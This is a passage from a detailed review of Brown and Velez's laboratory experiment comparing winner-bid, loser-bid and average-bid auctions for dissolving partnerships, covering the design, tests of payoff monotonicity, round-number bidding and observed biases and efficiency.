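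*The costs and benefits of symmetry in common-ownership allocation problems* (Brown and Velez, 2016) did use known values. It compared the winner-bid auction with divide-and-choose, which has the same rules as the Texas shootout. Naming the price should be a large advantage in divide-and-choose. Suppose the owners' values are 240 and 200. If the higher-value owner names 101, the other does better by selling for 101 than by buying and keeping 99, so the proposer gets 19 of the 20 units of equity surplus. If the lower-value owner goes first, they can name 119 and also get 19 units.

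The subjects showed no such first-mover advantage. Brown and Velez attribute the shortcomings of divide-and-choose mainly to reciprocity. For example, a seller who resents an offer of 101 could buy instead, which would cost the seller 2 and the proposer 38.

Divide-and-choose still did significantly better than the winner-bid auction, where bounded rationality significantly affected performance. Subjects in the auction bid less than Nash equilibrium predicted, and QRE models reproduced the pattern. According to Brown and Velez, this observation led to the theory of empirical equilibrium, so finding underbidding in the winner-bid auction again would be more a replication than a new test. The loser-bid and average-bid auctions were not part of that comparison and are a stricter test of the theory.

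### Forty periods with changing partners

In spring and summer 2016, 246 undergraduates at Texas A&M University took part in 12 new sessions, each with 14 to 30 people. Each session used one of the three auctions for all 40 periods. Every period, the software paired the subjects at random and gave one member of each pair the higher value, so everyone bid in both roles. In a session of 20 people, a subject met each of the other 19 about twice on average but never learned who they were, which made it hard to build reputations or make deals across periods.

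Each pair had two items to allocate. Both subjects valued item A equally, and the auction decided who got item B. The other subject received item A and the winner's payment. In one setting, item A was worth 50 points to both, while item B was worth 250 to one and 290 to the other. Their net values, meaning the gain from getting B instead of A, were therefore 200 and 240. If they bid 104 and 118 respectively in the winner-bid auction, the higher-value bidder gets item B, pays 118 and earns 172 points. The lower-value bidder gets item A and the 118, and earns 168. Brown and Velez included the second item partly to reduce the chance that people would bid for the pleasure of winning, since both subjects receive an item.

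Both subjects saw all the values before bidding. After entering a bid, a subject could enter a guess about the other's bid. The screen then showed who would get which item, the payment and both players' earnings. A table listed what could happen if the other bid was lower than, equal to or higher than the subject's own. The subject could try as many bids as they liked before confirming one.

This calculator probably prevented many mistakes about the rules that owners in an actual dispute might make. It did not calculate a bid's expected payoff, which depends on how often other people make each bid. Subjects had to learn those frequencies from experience. At the end of each period, they saw both bids, both values and both players' earnings for their own pair. Over the session, they saw about 20 opposing bids in each role.

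At the end, a random draw selected one period for payment, so subjects had no reason to balance earnings across periods. A point in that period was worth 10 cents, or 13 cents in the sessions with the lowest values. Subjects earned $25.87 on average for about two hours, including $5 for showing up.

The incentives in any single period were small. With 40 periods and 10 cents a point, a bid that earned 4 points less than the best one cost the bidder one cent on average. Weak payoff monotonicity requires people to respond even to differences this small.

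### Four pairs of values

Brown and Velez ran four types of session, each once with every auction. The table gives the values in net terms.

| Session type | Periods | Net values | Nash range | Equity surplus | Bids below the range | Subjects in winner-bid, average-bid and loser-bid sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–20 | 20 and 60 | 10 to 30 | 20 | 10 | 20, 30, 22 |
| 1 | 21–40 | 20 and 220 | 10 to 110 | 100 | 10 | the same people |
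| 2 | 1–20 | 200 and 240 | 100 to 120 | 20 | 100 | 26, 18, 18 |
| 2 | 21–40 | 200 and 400 | 100 to 200 | 100 | 100 | the same people |
| 3 | 1–40 | 200 and 400 | 100 to 200 | 100 | 100 | 20, 20, 20 |
| 4 | 1–40 | 200 and 240 | 100 to 120 | 20 | 100 | 20, 14, 18 |

The numbers of type 2 subjects used here differ from those in Brown and Velez's table, which lists 20 in each session. That would make the total 244 people instead of 246. The numbers of bids they report imply 26, 18 and 18 subjects, which gives the correct total.

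Moving from net values of 200 and 240 to 200 and 400 makes the equity surplus five times as large but leaves the bottom of the range at 100. Moving from 20 and 220 to 200 and 400 keeps the surplus at 100 and adds 90 possible bids below the range. These extra bids strengthen the predicted bias of the winner-bid auction.

The extra room below the range should make no difference in the loser-bid auction, where the room above it matters. The size of Brown and Velez's data set implies that the highest possible bids were 320 and 450 for the two long ranges, so every setting had at least 130 possible bids above the range. If changing the values shifted the division of the surplus equally in both auctions, room for low bids would be a poor explanation of the shift.

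The comparison between low and high ranges is imperfect because the sessions also differed in other ways. Item A was worth 100 points in the type 1 sessions and 50 in the others, and the exchange rate and participants were different.

In types 1 and 2, the surplus always grew in period 21, after subjects had already played 20 periods, so a change in their bids could reflect either the larger surplus or practice. For the high ranges, types 3 and 4 help to separate the two effects by allowing comparisons between subjects with equal practice. In the first 20 periods, type 3 had the large surplus and type 2 the small one. In periods 21 to 40, type 2 had the large surplus and type 4 the small one. The low ranges have no such comparison sessions, so the effect of moving from 20 and 60 to 20 and 220 cannot be separated from the effect of practice.

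A larger surplus also increases what the pair loses if the lower-value bidder gets the item, from 40 points with values of 200 and 240 to 200 points with values of 200 and 400. A 10-point error in a bid covers half of the short range but only a tenth of the long one. Equally careless bidders would therefore look closer to equilibrium when the surplus is large.

### What can twelve sessions identify?

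Brown and Velez chose the values, so they know what any bid would have earned against any other. They also know every bid that subjects in the opposite role made in a period. Each of those subjects was equally likely to be the partner, so averaging a bid's payoffs against all of their bids gives its exact expected payoff before the matching.

Bids are harder to compare with values when the experimenters do not assign the values. In *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership*, Oechssler and Roomets (2023) used an average-bid auction for an asset that paid €20 or nothing, depending on the color of a marble drawn from a bag with an unknown mix of colors. The asset's value to each subject depended on the subject's attitude to risk and ambiguity, which Oechssler and Roomets tried to measure with two further questions.

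The small number of bids is a limitation even with known payoffs. For each pair of values, a session produced between 180 and 400 bids per role, while subjects had between 161 and 451 possible bids to choose from. Many possible bids could appear only once or not at all, which makes it hard to tell whether subjects were more likely to choose one than another.

The 246 subjects are not independent observations, because people in the same session learn from the same opponents. A few aggressive bidders in the early periods could shift everyone's later bids. With one session for each auction and session type, that shift would look just like an effect of the auction. Brown and Velez cluster most of their standard errors by subject, which accounts for similarity among one person's choices but not for the influence that people in a session have on one another.

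They also compare whole sessions, which is safer but leaves few observations. Only four pairs of sessions allow a comparison of the winner-bid and loser-bid auctions. If the auctions did not differ, all four pairs would still show the predicted difference one time in 16. Ranking all three auctions gives a stronger test, because each session type has six possible orders, and the predicted order would occur in all four types by chance only once in 1,296 times. Güth and colleagues had every subject play under every rule, so they could compare the rules within each of their six sessions.

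More sessions would be especially useful for the average-bid auction. The theory predicts no particular price there, so different groups might settle on different prices. A single session shows the price one group settled on, but gives little evidence of how often other groups would settle on it too.

Oechssler and Roomets reduced the dependence among their 220 subjects by never pairing the same two people twice and by withholding the auction's outcome until the end. But their subjects went through the auction only once and could not learn from it. Velez and Brown's predictions apply to people whose bids have moved close to best replies, which may take many periods of feedback. Forty periods give subjects a chance to get that close, but also let them influence one another.

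Empirical equilibrium and refinements that discard weakly dominated bids predict the same direction of bias, so the direction alone would not show which is right. Telling them apart requires data on where in the Nash range the bids fall and how often people make dominated bids.

The experiment also differs from most real disputes because the bidders knew each other's values and changed roles. Divorcing owners rarely know each other's values exactly, and the ranking of prices that Güth and colleagues found with private values is a reason not to assume that the same bias would appear without that knowledge. An owner in a real dispute also keeps the same role throughout. A student who got a poor deal as the lower-value bidder could expect to be the higher-value bidder in about half of the remaining periods, and may have minded an unequal split less for that reason.

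## Whether bidders chose bids with higher expected payoffs

Weak payoff monotonicity applies to every pair of possible bids, and 451 allowed bids make 101,475 pairs for each role. (Brown and Velez give 101,926, which also counts each bid paired with itself.) For each pair, an experimenter would have to establish which bid people are more likely to make and which has the higher expected payoff. Brown and Velez say that no realistic data set could do this with hundreds of possible bids.

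Comparing how often people make even two different bids takes a lot of data. Suppose people in one role bid 105 with probability 2% and 104 with probability 1%. The largest samples have 400 bids, so the expected counts are eight and four at most, and a gap of that size often arises by chance. An experimenter would need about 2,300 bids to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

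Testing only a few important pairs would not help much, because the expected payoffs in each comparison depend on how often the other bidders make each of their bids. *Empirical Equilibrium* therefore recommends testing weaker implications of the property, such as a positive correlation between an action's expected payoff and the probability that people choose it. Brown and Velez tested for this kind of payoff tracking in three ways.

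### Payoffs in a single period

All three tests use the same calculation. For every period of every session, Brown and Velez worked out what each allowed bid would have earned on average against the bids that people in the opposite role made in that period.

Suppose that the net values are 200 and 240, and that ten lower-value bidders in the winner-bid auction bid 60, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 100 and 105. A higher-value bidder is equally likely to meet any of them. A higher-value bidder who bids 100 beats nine of the ten, because the higher-value bidder wins ties, and keeps 140 each time. Against the tenth, the higher-value bidder loses and receives 105, so the expected payoff is 136.5.

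| Higher-value bidder's bid | Opponents beaten | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 |
| 95 | 6 | 127.5 |
| 99 | 6 | 125.1 |
| 100 | 9 | 136.5 |
| 105 | 10 | 135 |
| 120 | 10 | 120 |
| 150 | 10 | 90 |
| 290 | 10 | −50 |

The payoff jumps by 11.4 points between 99 and 100 because three opponents bid exactly 100. With only 7 to 15 opposing bids per period, jumps like this are common and partly accidental. The calculation gives the exact expected payoff for that period, but only a rough estimate of what a bid would earn against the opponents' usual behavior, which is what the theory is about. Brown and Velez repeated the analysis with all the opposing bids from a session under one pair of values. This made the payoffs less noisy and did not change the conclusions.

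### Played bids, unplayed bids and the top 5%

The first test compares the average payoff of the bids subjects made with that of the bids nobody made. The bids subjects made had the higher average in all 12 sessions. If neither group had an advantage, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. The bids subjects made also did better in all 18 combinations of session and pair of values, although this adds less evidence than it seems to, because six sessions contribute two combinations each with the same people.

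This test is easy to pass. In the example above, every bid up to 150 earns at least 88.5, while the bids from 151 to 290 earn 19.5 on average. A bidder who chose at random among the bids up to 150 would almost certainly pass. The result rules out completely random bidding, but bidders could produce it just by avoiding very bad bids.

For the second test, Brown and Velez ranked the possible bids in each period by expected payoff and divided them into 20 equal groups. Higher-value bidders in the winner-bid auction chose a bid from the top group, the best 5%, about 45% of the time, nine times as often as random bidding would.

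In the example, which has 291 allowed bids, the top 5% consists of about 15 bids: 95 and everything from 100 to 113. Their payoffs range from 127 to 136.5. Choosing from this group almost half the time is much harder than avoiding bids over 150. Still, a bid in the group can earn 9.5 points less than the best bid, nearly half of the equity surplus of 20, and more than half of the choices fell outside the group.

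The ranking is less informative for the lower-value bidder in the same auction. If every higher-value bidder bids at least 102, all bids from 0 to 102 lose and earn the same payment, and no other bid earns more. These 103 bids tie for first, but the top 5% should contain only about 15 bids. The number of choices counted as top choices therefore depends on how the analyst ranks ties.

Subjects could not see the current period's bids before choosing their own, so they had to rely on the opposing bids they had seen earlier. Brown and Velez find it remarkable that subjects still did so well. When a group's bids were changing, even a careful bidder would sometimes have chosen the best reply to the previous periods' bids instead of the current ones. In this respect the tests probably understate how well subjects used what they knew.

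### The conditional logit

The third test measures how strongly bids depend on expected payoffs, using a conditional logit, a statistical model of a choice among several options (here, the allowed bids). In its simplest version, as in the logit QRE, a bid's probability is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the bid's expected payoff in that period and β takes the place of λ. Unlike in the QRE, the expected payoffs are calculated from the bids that subjects actually made, so there is no equilibrium to solve for. A positive β means that bids with higher expected payoffs are more likely.

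The data have one row for each allowed bid in each choice, for a total of 3,301,358. This total can be misleading because the rows come from only 9,840 choices, made by 246 people in 12 sessions, with about 335 allowed bids per choice.

Brown and Velez estimate β at 0.042, with a standard error of 0.002. Only differences in payoff matter in this model. A bid that earns *x* points more than another is exp(0.042*x*) times as likely:

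| Difference in expected payoff | How many times as likely the better bid is |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.04 |
| 4 points (one cent in expected earnings) | 1.18 |
| 10 points | 1.5 |
| 100 points | 67 |

A bidder with this β whose three possible bids have expected payoffs of 107, 102 and 88 would choose them about 44%, 36% and 20% of the time, so even the worst bid would be frequent.

Brown and Velez estimate that 100 extra points of expected payoff raise the probability of choosing a bid by 15 percentage points. The coefficient implies a similar figure for a typical bid. With 335 possible bids, the average probability is 0.3%, and 100 extra points multiply the odds by 67, which raises the probability to 16.6%. But the effect is far from proportional, since 10 extra points raise the probability only from 0.30% to 0.45%. In the settings with an equity surplus of 20, a gap of 100 points separates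 a reasonable bid from a terrible one. Two reasonable bids usually differ by a few points, and the estimated response to a difference of that size is modest.

A positive β is also weaker evidence for the bias argument than it may appear. That argument depends on bids with almost equal payoffs. To support a price of 106 in the winner-bid auction, the lower-value bidder must sometimes bid 106, and the argument limits how often they can do so by requiring bids such as 98 to be at least as common. If the other owner almost never bids below 106, bids of 98 and 106 earn nearly the same. A logit model makes them almost equally common, as the argument needs, but this follows from the model's formula. The estimate of β reflects all the payoff differences in the data, including very large ones, so it cannot confirm that real bidders treat near-ties this way.

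### Changes over time and between auctions

In a second version of the model, the response to payoffs can change from period to period. The coefficient starts at 0.028 and rises by 0.001 each period, reaching about 0.07 by period 40. (The rise is printed to only one significant digit, so the final value could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.09.) A bid with a 10-point higher expected payoff than another is about a third more likely to be chosen at the start and about twice as likely by the end.

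Brown and Velez consider the rise too small to matter economically because it has little effect on the probabilities of individual bids. It does matter for the theory, whose predictions are for payoff-monotone bidders who are also moving toward best replies. Such bidders should respond more strongly to payoffs as they get closer to best replies.

Learning may not be the cause of the rise, because in half of the sessions the equity surplus became five times as large in period 21, which may have changed how subjects responded to a given difference in points. A third version of the model shows the same rise with controls for the pair of values, but a control that is the same for every bid in a choice cancels out of the logit formula. These controls can help separate the two explanations only if the payoff coefficient is allowed to vary with them.

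The third version also compares the auctions. Before adding the rise over periods, the coefficient for a lower-value bidder is 0.037 in the average-bid auction, 0.039 in the winner-bid auction and 0.024 in the loser-bid auction. The loser-bid coefficient is more than four standard errors below the average-bid coefficient. The winner-bid coefficient is less than one standard error above the average-bid coefficient, so the published table's marking of that difference as highly significant looks like a misprint.

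Subjects' bids tracked expected payoffs in all three auctions, but less closely in the loser-bid auction. The theory's predictions for the winner-bid and loser-bid auctions are mirror images, and it does not explain why subjects would do worse in one than in the other. Because the response was weaker in the loser-bid auction, bids there should stay further from equilibrium, which makes the predicted bias less certain to appear.

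### Round numbers

The third version of the model also shows that bidders strongly preferred round numbers. It has separate coefficients for bids divisible by 5, 10 and 50, which are added together when more than one applies, so a multiple of 50 gets all three.

| Bid | Sum of coefficients | Likelihood relative to a non-round bid with the same payoff | Payoff advantage with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
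| Multiple of 5 but not 10 | 1.752 | 6 times | about 30 points |
| Multiple of 10 but not 50 | 2.515 | 12 times | about 45 points |
| Multiple of 50 | 3.627 | 38 times | about 65 points |

The last column applies to a lower-value bidder halfway through a session of the average-bid auction, whose payoff coefficient is about 0.057. In the settings where the equity surplus was 20, the attraction of a multiple of five was worth more than the whole surplus.

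On a scale where 0 means no better than assuming that all bids are equally likely and 1 means perfect prediction, the model scores 0.14 with payoffs alone. Adding the round-number terms and the differences between auctions and roles raises the score to 0.31, a slightly larger improvement than payoffs made alone. Knowing which numbers are round helps at least as much in predicting someone's exact bid as knowing each bid's expected payoff.

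Round numbers attract bidders partly because they can yield higher payoffs. When several lower-value bidders bid 100, a higher-value bidder does much better bidding 100 than 99, because ties go to the higher-value bidder. The model already accounts for this through the expected payoffs, so the round-number coefficients measure only the remaining attraction.

The remaining deviations are enough to reject exact monotonicity. For the lower-value bidder in the winner-bid auction with values of 200 and 240, 104 weakly dominates 105, so weak payoff monotonicity requires 104 to be at least as common. A bidder who rounds will violate this by choosing 105 more often. *Empirical Equilibrium* recommends comparing bids where one weakly dominates the other because this requires no estimate of the opponents' distribution. Such comparisons have also revealed violations in second-price auctions.

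Weak payoff monotonicity is also implausibly strict about ties. If all higher-value bidders bid at least 102, the lower-value bidder gets the same payoff from a bid of 3 as from a bid of 100, so the two bids must be equally common. A single bid of 50 from a higher-value bidder would give the bid of 100 the higher payoff. *Empirical Equilibrium* calls this requirement uncomfortable and lists rounding, framing effects and concern for other people's payoffs as likely causes of violations.

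### A weaker version of the property

In response, Velez and Brown treat weak payoff monotonicity as a neat expression of the tendency to choose better actions more often, not as a "bullet proof" description of behavior. Their relaxed version, *m*-weak payoff monotonicity, requires only that a bid be at least *m* times as common as any bid with an equal or lower expected payoff. Setting *m* = 1 gives weak payoff monotonicity, *m* = 0.5 allows a bid to be up to twice as common as one with an equal or higher expected payoff, and *m* = 0 imposes no restriction. An *m*-empirical equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that such behavior can approach, so lowering *m* gradually readmits the equilibria that the refinement had discarded.

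Velez and Brown claim the bias only when *m* is close to 1, and leave open how low *m* can be. *Empirical Equilibrium*, written a year earlier, states more broadly that the essence of the results holds for any *m* above zero.

A simple calculation suggests how the two statements fit together. In the winner-bid auction, take a price *k* units above the bottom of a Nash range of length *S*, with enough room for lower bids. At least 2*k* other bids never pay the lower-value bidder less than a bid equal to the price. Each of them must be at least *m* times as common as that bid, so its probability is at most 1/(2*km* + 1). To stop the other owner from undercutting, its probability must be at least 1/(2(*S* − *k*) + 1). Both conditions can hold only if

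*k* ≤ *S*/(1 + *m*).

For the range from 100 to 120, this gives the following limits, with the loser-bid prices as the mirror image:

| *m* | Highest winner-bid price | Lowest loser-bid price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 113 | 107 |
| 0.17 | 117 | 103 |
| 0.03 | 119 | 101 |

These limits follow from weak dominance alone. At *m* = 1 the full argument gives 106 and 114, which are further apart, so the predicted prices in the two auctions stay separate when *m* falls slightly. For any *m* above zero, the condition excludes the top price in one auction and the bottom price in the other, so some bias always remains, though almost none at low values of *m*.

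The round-number estimates imply roughly the two lowest values in the table. If a multiple of five is six times as common as a neighboring bid with the same payoff, *m* can be at most about 0.17, and for multiples of 50 the limit is about 0.03. These limits are far below the values near 1 for which Velez and Brown can guarantee that the prices will separate.

The bias may still survive rounding, because a single *m* describes rounding badly. A low *m* allows the lower-value bidder to favor the one bid that supports a high price over all other bids. But people who round favor 90, 95 and 100 as well as 110, and those lower bids still limit how often they can bid 110. If everyone used only multiples of five, the bias would be about as strong as with exact monotonicity. Bidding in the experiment fell somewhere between this case and no rounding. A weaker property that compared round bids only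 with equally round ones would probably fit the data better than any single *m*. The logit results give some support for this, since higher-payoff bids are still more common after the model accounts for round numbers.

In the 2026 version of *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, Velez and Brown describe the general evidence for payoff monotonicity as indirect, because it consists mainly of the good fit of models that assume it. They add that this evidence concerns the ranking of actions by payoff, not the requirement that equally good actions be equally common. Their positive results rely on a much weaker assumption, that people play their dominant strategies with some positive probability. The results hold despite rounding, spite and framing effects as long as this remains true.

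This change cannot help in the partnership auctions, because neither owner has a dominant strategy. In the winner-bid auction, a lower-value owner who values the partnership at 200 earns more by bidding 100 than 90 if the other owner bids 95, but more by bidding 90 if the other owner bids 80. The predicted bias in these auctions still depends on how often people make one imperfect bid compared with another.

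### Individuals, risk and habit

The tests combine the choices of many people, and a group can satisfy weak payoff monotonicity even when some of its members do not. Suppose three bids earn 107, 102 and 88, and 70% of people always make the first, 20% always make the second and 10% always make the third. The group makes better bids more often, although 30% of its members never make the best one. Within a single period, if everyone in a role faces the same payoffs and satisfies the property, their combined frequencies satisfy it too.

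For predicting average prices in the experiment, the group's behavior matters more than any individual's. Partners changed at random, so the group's distribution of bids determined what each bid would earn and whether undercutting would be profitable. In a divorce, however, each owner faces one particular person. If that person is among the 10%, knowing that the population as a whole tracks payoffs doesn't help much.

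The payoff calculation also assumes that people are risk-neutral and care only about their own earnings. In the example with ten opponents, a higher-value bidder earns 135 for certain by bidding 105. Bidding 100 earns 140 nine times out of ten and 105 otherwise, which averages 136.5. A cautious person could reasonably prefer to bid 105, but in the tests this would count as a 1.5-point mistake. Someone who gave up points to punish a greedy partner would also seem to respond badly to payoffs, even if they were doing what they wanted. Some of the apparent noise may therefore come from people sensibly pursuing goals that the calculation leaves out.

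Conversely, a habit can be mistaken for a response to payoffs. In the same example, a higher-value bidder who always bids half their value would bid 120, which earns 120 points and ranks 34th out of 291 possible bids. A lower-value bidder with the same habit would bid 100, which ties for first in the ranking whenever all the opposing bids are 102 or more. Bidders who never thought about how often others made each bid could therefore pass the first test and contribute to a positive β.

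Half-value bidding would not explain why bidders responded more to payoffs as the session went on, since those bids stay the same as long as the values do. Comparing auctions distinguishes this habit from payoff tracking better than looking for a correlation within a single auction, because the two predict opposite biases.

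## The bias and efficiency observed under different values

Payoff tracking and the habit of bidding half one's value predict opposite biases. Brown and Velez observed the biases that payoff tracking predicts. Under every pair of values they tried, the winner-bid auction favored the higher-value bidder and the loser-bid auction favored the lower-value bidder. The apparent size of the bias depended on how often the higher-value owner got the item, which varied a lot with the values.

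### A common scale for payoffs and bids

Comparing earnings in points would be misleading, because the higher-value bidder can always guarantee a larger payoff. Brown and Velez therefore subtract what each bidder can guarantee and divide the rest by the equity surplus:

standardized payoff = (payoff − half the bidder's own value) / equity surplus.

With values of 200 and 240 and a price of 104, the higher-value bidder keeps the item and earns 136, 16 more than the guaranteed 120, for a standardized payoff of 16/20, or 0.8. The lower-value bidder earns 104, for a standardized payoff of 0.2. Whenever the higher-value bidder gets the item, the outcome is efficient and the two standardized payoffs add to 1. If the lower-value bidder gets it, the pair has only 200 points to share, 20 fewer than their combined guarantees, and the standardized payoffs add to −1.

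For bids, the scale starts at the bottom of the Nash range for both bidders:

standardized bid = (bid − half the lower value) / equity surplus.

The Nash range then runs from 0 to 1. In the same example, a bid of 104 becomes 0.2, a bid of 90 becomes −0.5 and a bid of 130 becomes 1.5.

### Who earned more

| Average standardized payoff | Winner-bid | Average-bid | Loser-bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-value bidder | 0.406 | 0.215 | −0.025 |
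| Lower-value bidder | 0.122 | 0.220 | 0.335 |

In each of the two extreme auctions, the bidder whom the theory favors earned more. Higher-value bidders in the loser-bid auction earned slightly less than they could have guaranteed by always bidding half their value.

The direction was the same in all eight sessions of these two auctions, which would happen one time in 256 if neither role had an advantage. Differences in skill cannot explain this because the same people played both roles. Of the 164 subjects in these sessions, 134 (82%) earned more on the standardized scale in the role the theory favors.

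The average-bid auction was almost perfectly even overall, partly because uneven splits in individual sessions cancelled out. The higher-value bidder earned more in three of the six combinations of session and values, and the lower-value bidder earned more in the other three. One group of 18 people showed both patterns. With values of 200 and 240, their payoffs averaged 0.217 as higher-value bidders and −0.006 as lower-value bidders. After the values changed to 200 and 400, the averages were 0.215 and 0.429. This variation is compatible with a theory that allows any price in the Nash range.

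### Why the advantage reverses when the wrong owner wins

Let *s* be the price on the standardized scale. If the higher-value bidder gets the item, the lower-value bidder's payoff is *s* and the higher-value bidder's is 1 − *s*. If the lower-value bidder gets it at the same price, both payoffs change sign, becoming −*s* and *s* − 1.

At a price of 104, for example, a higher-value bidder who wins is 16 points above their guarantee. A higher-value bidder who loses receives 104, which is 16 points below it. A low price is good for an owner who is buying and bad for the same owner when they end up selling. Brown and Velez's regressions show this pattern in the average payoffs:

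| Who gets the item | Whose payoff | Winner-bid | Average-bid | Loser-bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-value bidder | Higher-value bidder | 0.832 | 0.584 | 0.118 |
| Higher-value bidder | Lower-value bidder | 0.167 | 0.416 | 0.882 |
| Lower-value bidder | Higher-value bidder | −0.974 | −0.721 | −0.295 |
| Lower-value bidder | Lower-value bidder | −0.026 | −0.279 | −0.705 |

In efficient outcomes, then, the higher-value bidder received about 83% of the equity surplus in the winner-bid auction, 58% in the average-bid auction and 12% in the loser-bid auction. The lower-value bidder's payoff in these outcomes is also the average price, so in a range from 100 to 120 the prices would be about 103, 108 and 118. (For the average-bid auction, Brown and Velez's text puts the standardized price at 0.386, but their regressions of both payoffs and bids give 0.416.)

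The bias is much smaller in overall payoffs than in efficient outcomes because inefficient outcomes cancel part of it. If the price were always 0.167 and the lower-value bidder got the item half the time, both bidders would average zero, so their payoffs would show no bias. In the winner-bid auction, the higher-value bidder's advantage was 0.665 in efficient outcomes but 0.284 overall.

Brown and Velez regard the efficient outcomes as the better guide to the bias because they expect inefficient ones to become rarer with experience. The efficient share rose by about 0.4 percentage points per period while the values stayed the same. Looking only at efficient outcomes reduces the measured bias. In the winner-bid auction, it excludes many of the higher-value bidder's lowest bids and raises that bidder's average bid from −0.066 to 0.168, so the selected prices are less favorable to them. In the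 loser-bid auction, it excludes many of the lower-value bidder's highest bids and lowers that bidder's average from 1.334 to 0.882.

The bids also show how the favored bidder could lose by seeking too favorable a price. When the lower-value bidder won a winner-bid auction, the higher-value bidder had bid 0.82 surpluses below the Nash range on average. When the lower-value bidder won a loser-bid auction, the lower-value bidder had bid 2.19, more than one surplus above the range. Some of this is automatic, since the lower-value bidder can win only if one bid is unusually low or the other unusually high. But it helps explain who bore the losses from these mistakes, because a bidder who tries to buy at a very low price may have to sell at a very low price instead.

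### Average bids and the predicted bounds

In all six combinations of session type and values, both types of bidder bid least in the winner-bid auction and most in the loser-bid auction, with the average-bid auction in between. If each session counts as one observation, this order would occur by chance once in 1,296 times. The theory predicts only that bids are lower in the winner-bid auction than in the loser-bid auction.

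The predictions about prices are more specific. Near an equilibrium, the higher-value bidder's bid sets the price in the winner-bid auction, and the lower-value bidder's bid sets it in the loser-bid auction. The table compares the averages of these bids, converted back into points, with the prices that payoff tracking permits.

| Net values | Session type | Winner-bid: permitted prices | Higher-value bidder's average bid | Loser-bid: permitted prices | Lower-value bidder's average bid |
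|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 60 | 1 | 10 to 20 | 16 | 24 to 30 | 33 |
| 20 and 220 | 1 | 10 to 73 | 30 | 77 to 110 | 100 |
| 200 and 240 | 2 | 100 to 106 | 90 | 114 to 120 | 135 |
| 200 and 240 | 4 | 100 to 106 | 89 | 114 to 120 | 140 |
| 200 and 400 | 2 | 100 to 133 | 129 | 167 to 200 | 194 |
| 200 and 400 | 3 | 100 to 133 | 115 | 167 to 200 | 203 |

With an equity surplus of 100, five of the six averages fall within the bounds, and the sixth is only three points too high. With a surplus of 20, only one of the six falls within them. Every average that misses the bounds lies outside the Nash range, past the end toward which the theory predicts a bias, so none suggests a weaker bias than predicted. But the bounds apply only to behavior close to a Nash equilibrium, and bids outside the range are not close to one. The sessions with a small surplus therefore support the predicted direction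 of the bias but provide little evidence about its limits.

The other bidder's average should lie outside the Nash range or very near its edge. In the loser-bid auction, the higher-value bidder's average was above the range in all six settings. In the winner-bid auction, the theory puts the lower-value bidder's average less than one point above the bottom of the range. This prediction does not apply with values of 20 and 220, where there are too few low bids. It held in four of the other five settings. With values of 20 and 60, the average was 12.4, above the limit of 11.

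Averaged over all sessions, both bidders in the winner-bid auction bid below the range, at −0.066 and −0.381. Brown and Velez note that this replicates the underbidding in their earlier comparison of the winner-bid auction with divide-and-choose.

### Why a small surplus makes bids look wild

The higher-value bidder's bids varied less in the type 4 winner-bid session, where the values were 200 and 240, than in the type 3 session, where they were 200 and 400. The standard deviations were 24 and 41 points. Standardized bids in the sessions with values of 200 and 240 seem very erratic because they are divided by a surplus of 20 instead of 100, which turns these standard deviations into 1.20 and 0.41 surpluses.

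Rescaling does not affect who wins, though, and the higher-value bidder won more often when the surplus was large. Between the same two sessions, the gap between the two roles' average bids grew from 6 points to 40, while the spread of the bids grew by only about 50% to 75%. The two groups of bids therefore overlapped less, so the lower-value bidder won fewer items.

The high bids in the type 4 loser-bid session call for particular caution. They averaged 145 and 140, near the middle of the allowed range of 0 to 290, where random bids would also average, so the bids alone could reflect confusion. The payoffs, however, rule out completely random bidding. If both owners drew bids at random from the same distribution, each would win about half the time at prices unrelated to their role, and both standardized payoffs would be close to zero. They averaged 0.349 for the lower-value bidder and −0.171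 for the higher-value bidder.

### Surplus, practice and room for low bids

In session type 2, the values changed from 200 and 240 to 200 and 400 after 20 periods, and the efficient share rose in all three auctions. It went from 66% to 83% in the winner-bid auction, from 61% to 82% in the average-bid auction and from 57% to 69% in the loser-bid auction. Practice explains little of this improvement, and the larger surplus seems to have mattered more. The type 4 subjects played all 40 periods with values of 200 and 240, and their efficient shares of 68%, 60% and 59% were close to those of the type 2 subjects in the first 20 periods. The type 3 subjects had values of 200 and 400 from the start and achieved 82%, 77% and 69%.

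One reason could be that giving the item to the wrong owner costs the pair more when the surplus is large. The design cannot separate this effect from that of the wider Nash range, because both the loss and the range grow with the difference between the values.

Raising the values from 20 and 220 to 200 and 400 adds 90 low bids, which reduces the highest permitted standardized price in the winner-bid auction from 0.63 to 0.33. The data show no corresponding shift. The higher-value bidder's average bid was 0.198 with values of 20 and 220, and 0.292 and 0.154 in the two sessions with values of 200 and 400. The lower-value bidder did not earn less in those two sessions, with payoffs of 0.221 and 0.203 compared with 0.176 under the original values.

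This does not contradict the theory, which sets a ceiling on the price without requiring the price to reach it. The group with little room settled far below its ceiling. But these sessions provide no evidence that remote bids matter.

With a surplus of 20, bids in the winner-bid auction fell relative to the range when there was more room below it, from an average of 0.31 to about −0.53 for the higher-value bidder. Much of this fall could be mechanical, because with values of 20 and 60 a bid of zero is only 0.5 surpluses below the range, so nobody could bid as far below it as people did in the other sessions. Bids in the loser-bid auction also moved further from the range, from 1.17 to 1.77 and 2.02 for the lower-value bidder, although the room below should make no difference there. Whatever made bids more extreme in those sessions affected both auctions.

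### Which bidder's bids vary more

Because the lower-value bidder is the one who randomizes near an equilibrium of the winner-bid auction, their bids should vary more there. In the loser-bid auction, the higher-value bidder's should. (Brown and Velez's text reverses the two roles when it states this prediction, but the counts they report follow the theory.)

The higher-value bidder's bids varied more than the lower-value bidder's in all six loser-bid settings, but less in four of the six winner-bid settings. Some differences were slight. In the type 2 winner-bid session with values of 200 and 240, the standard deviations were 30 points for the lower-value bidder and 29 for the higher-value bidder.

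One of the two exceptions is a problem for the theory. The winner-bid session with values of 20 and 220 had the highest efficiency in the experiment, so its bids should have been among the closest to equilibrium. Yet the higher-value bidder's standard deviation was 14.5 points, while the lower-value bidder's was only 9.4.

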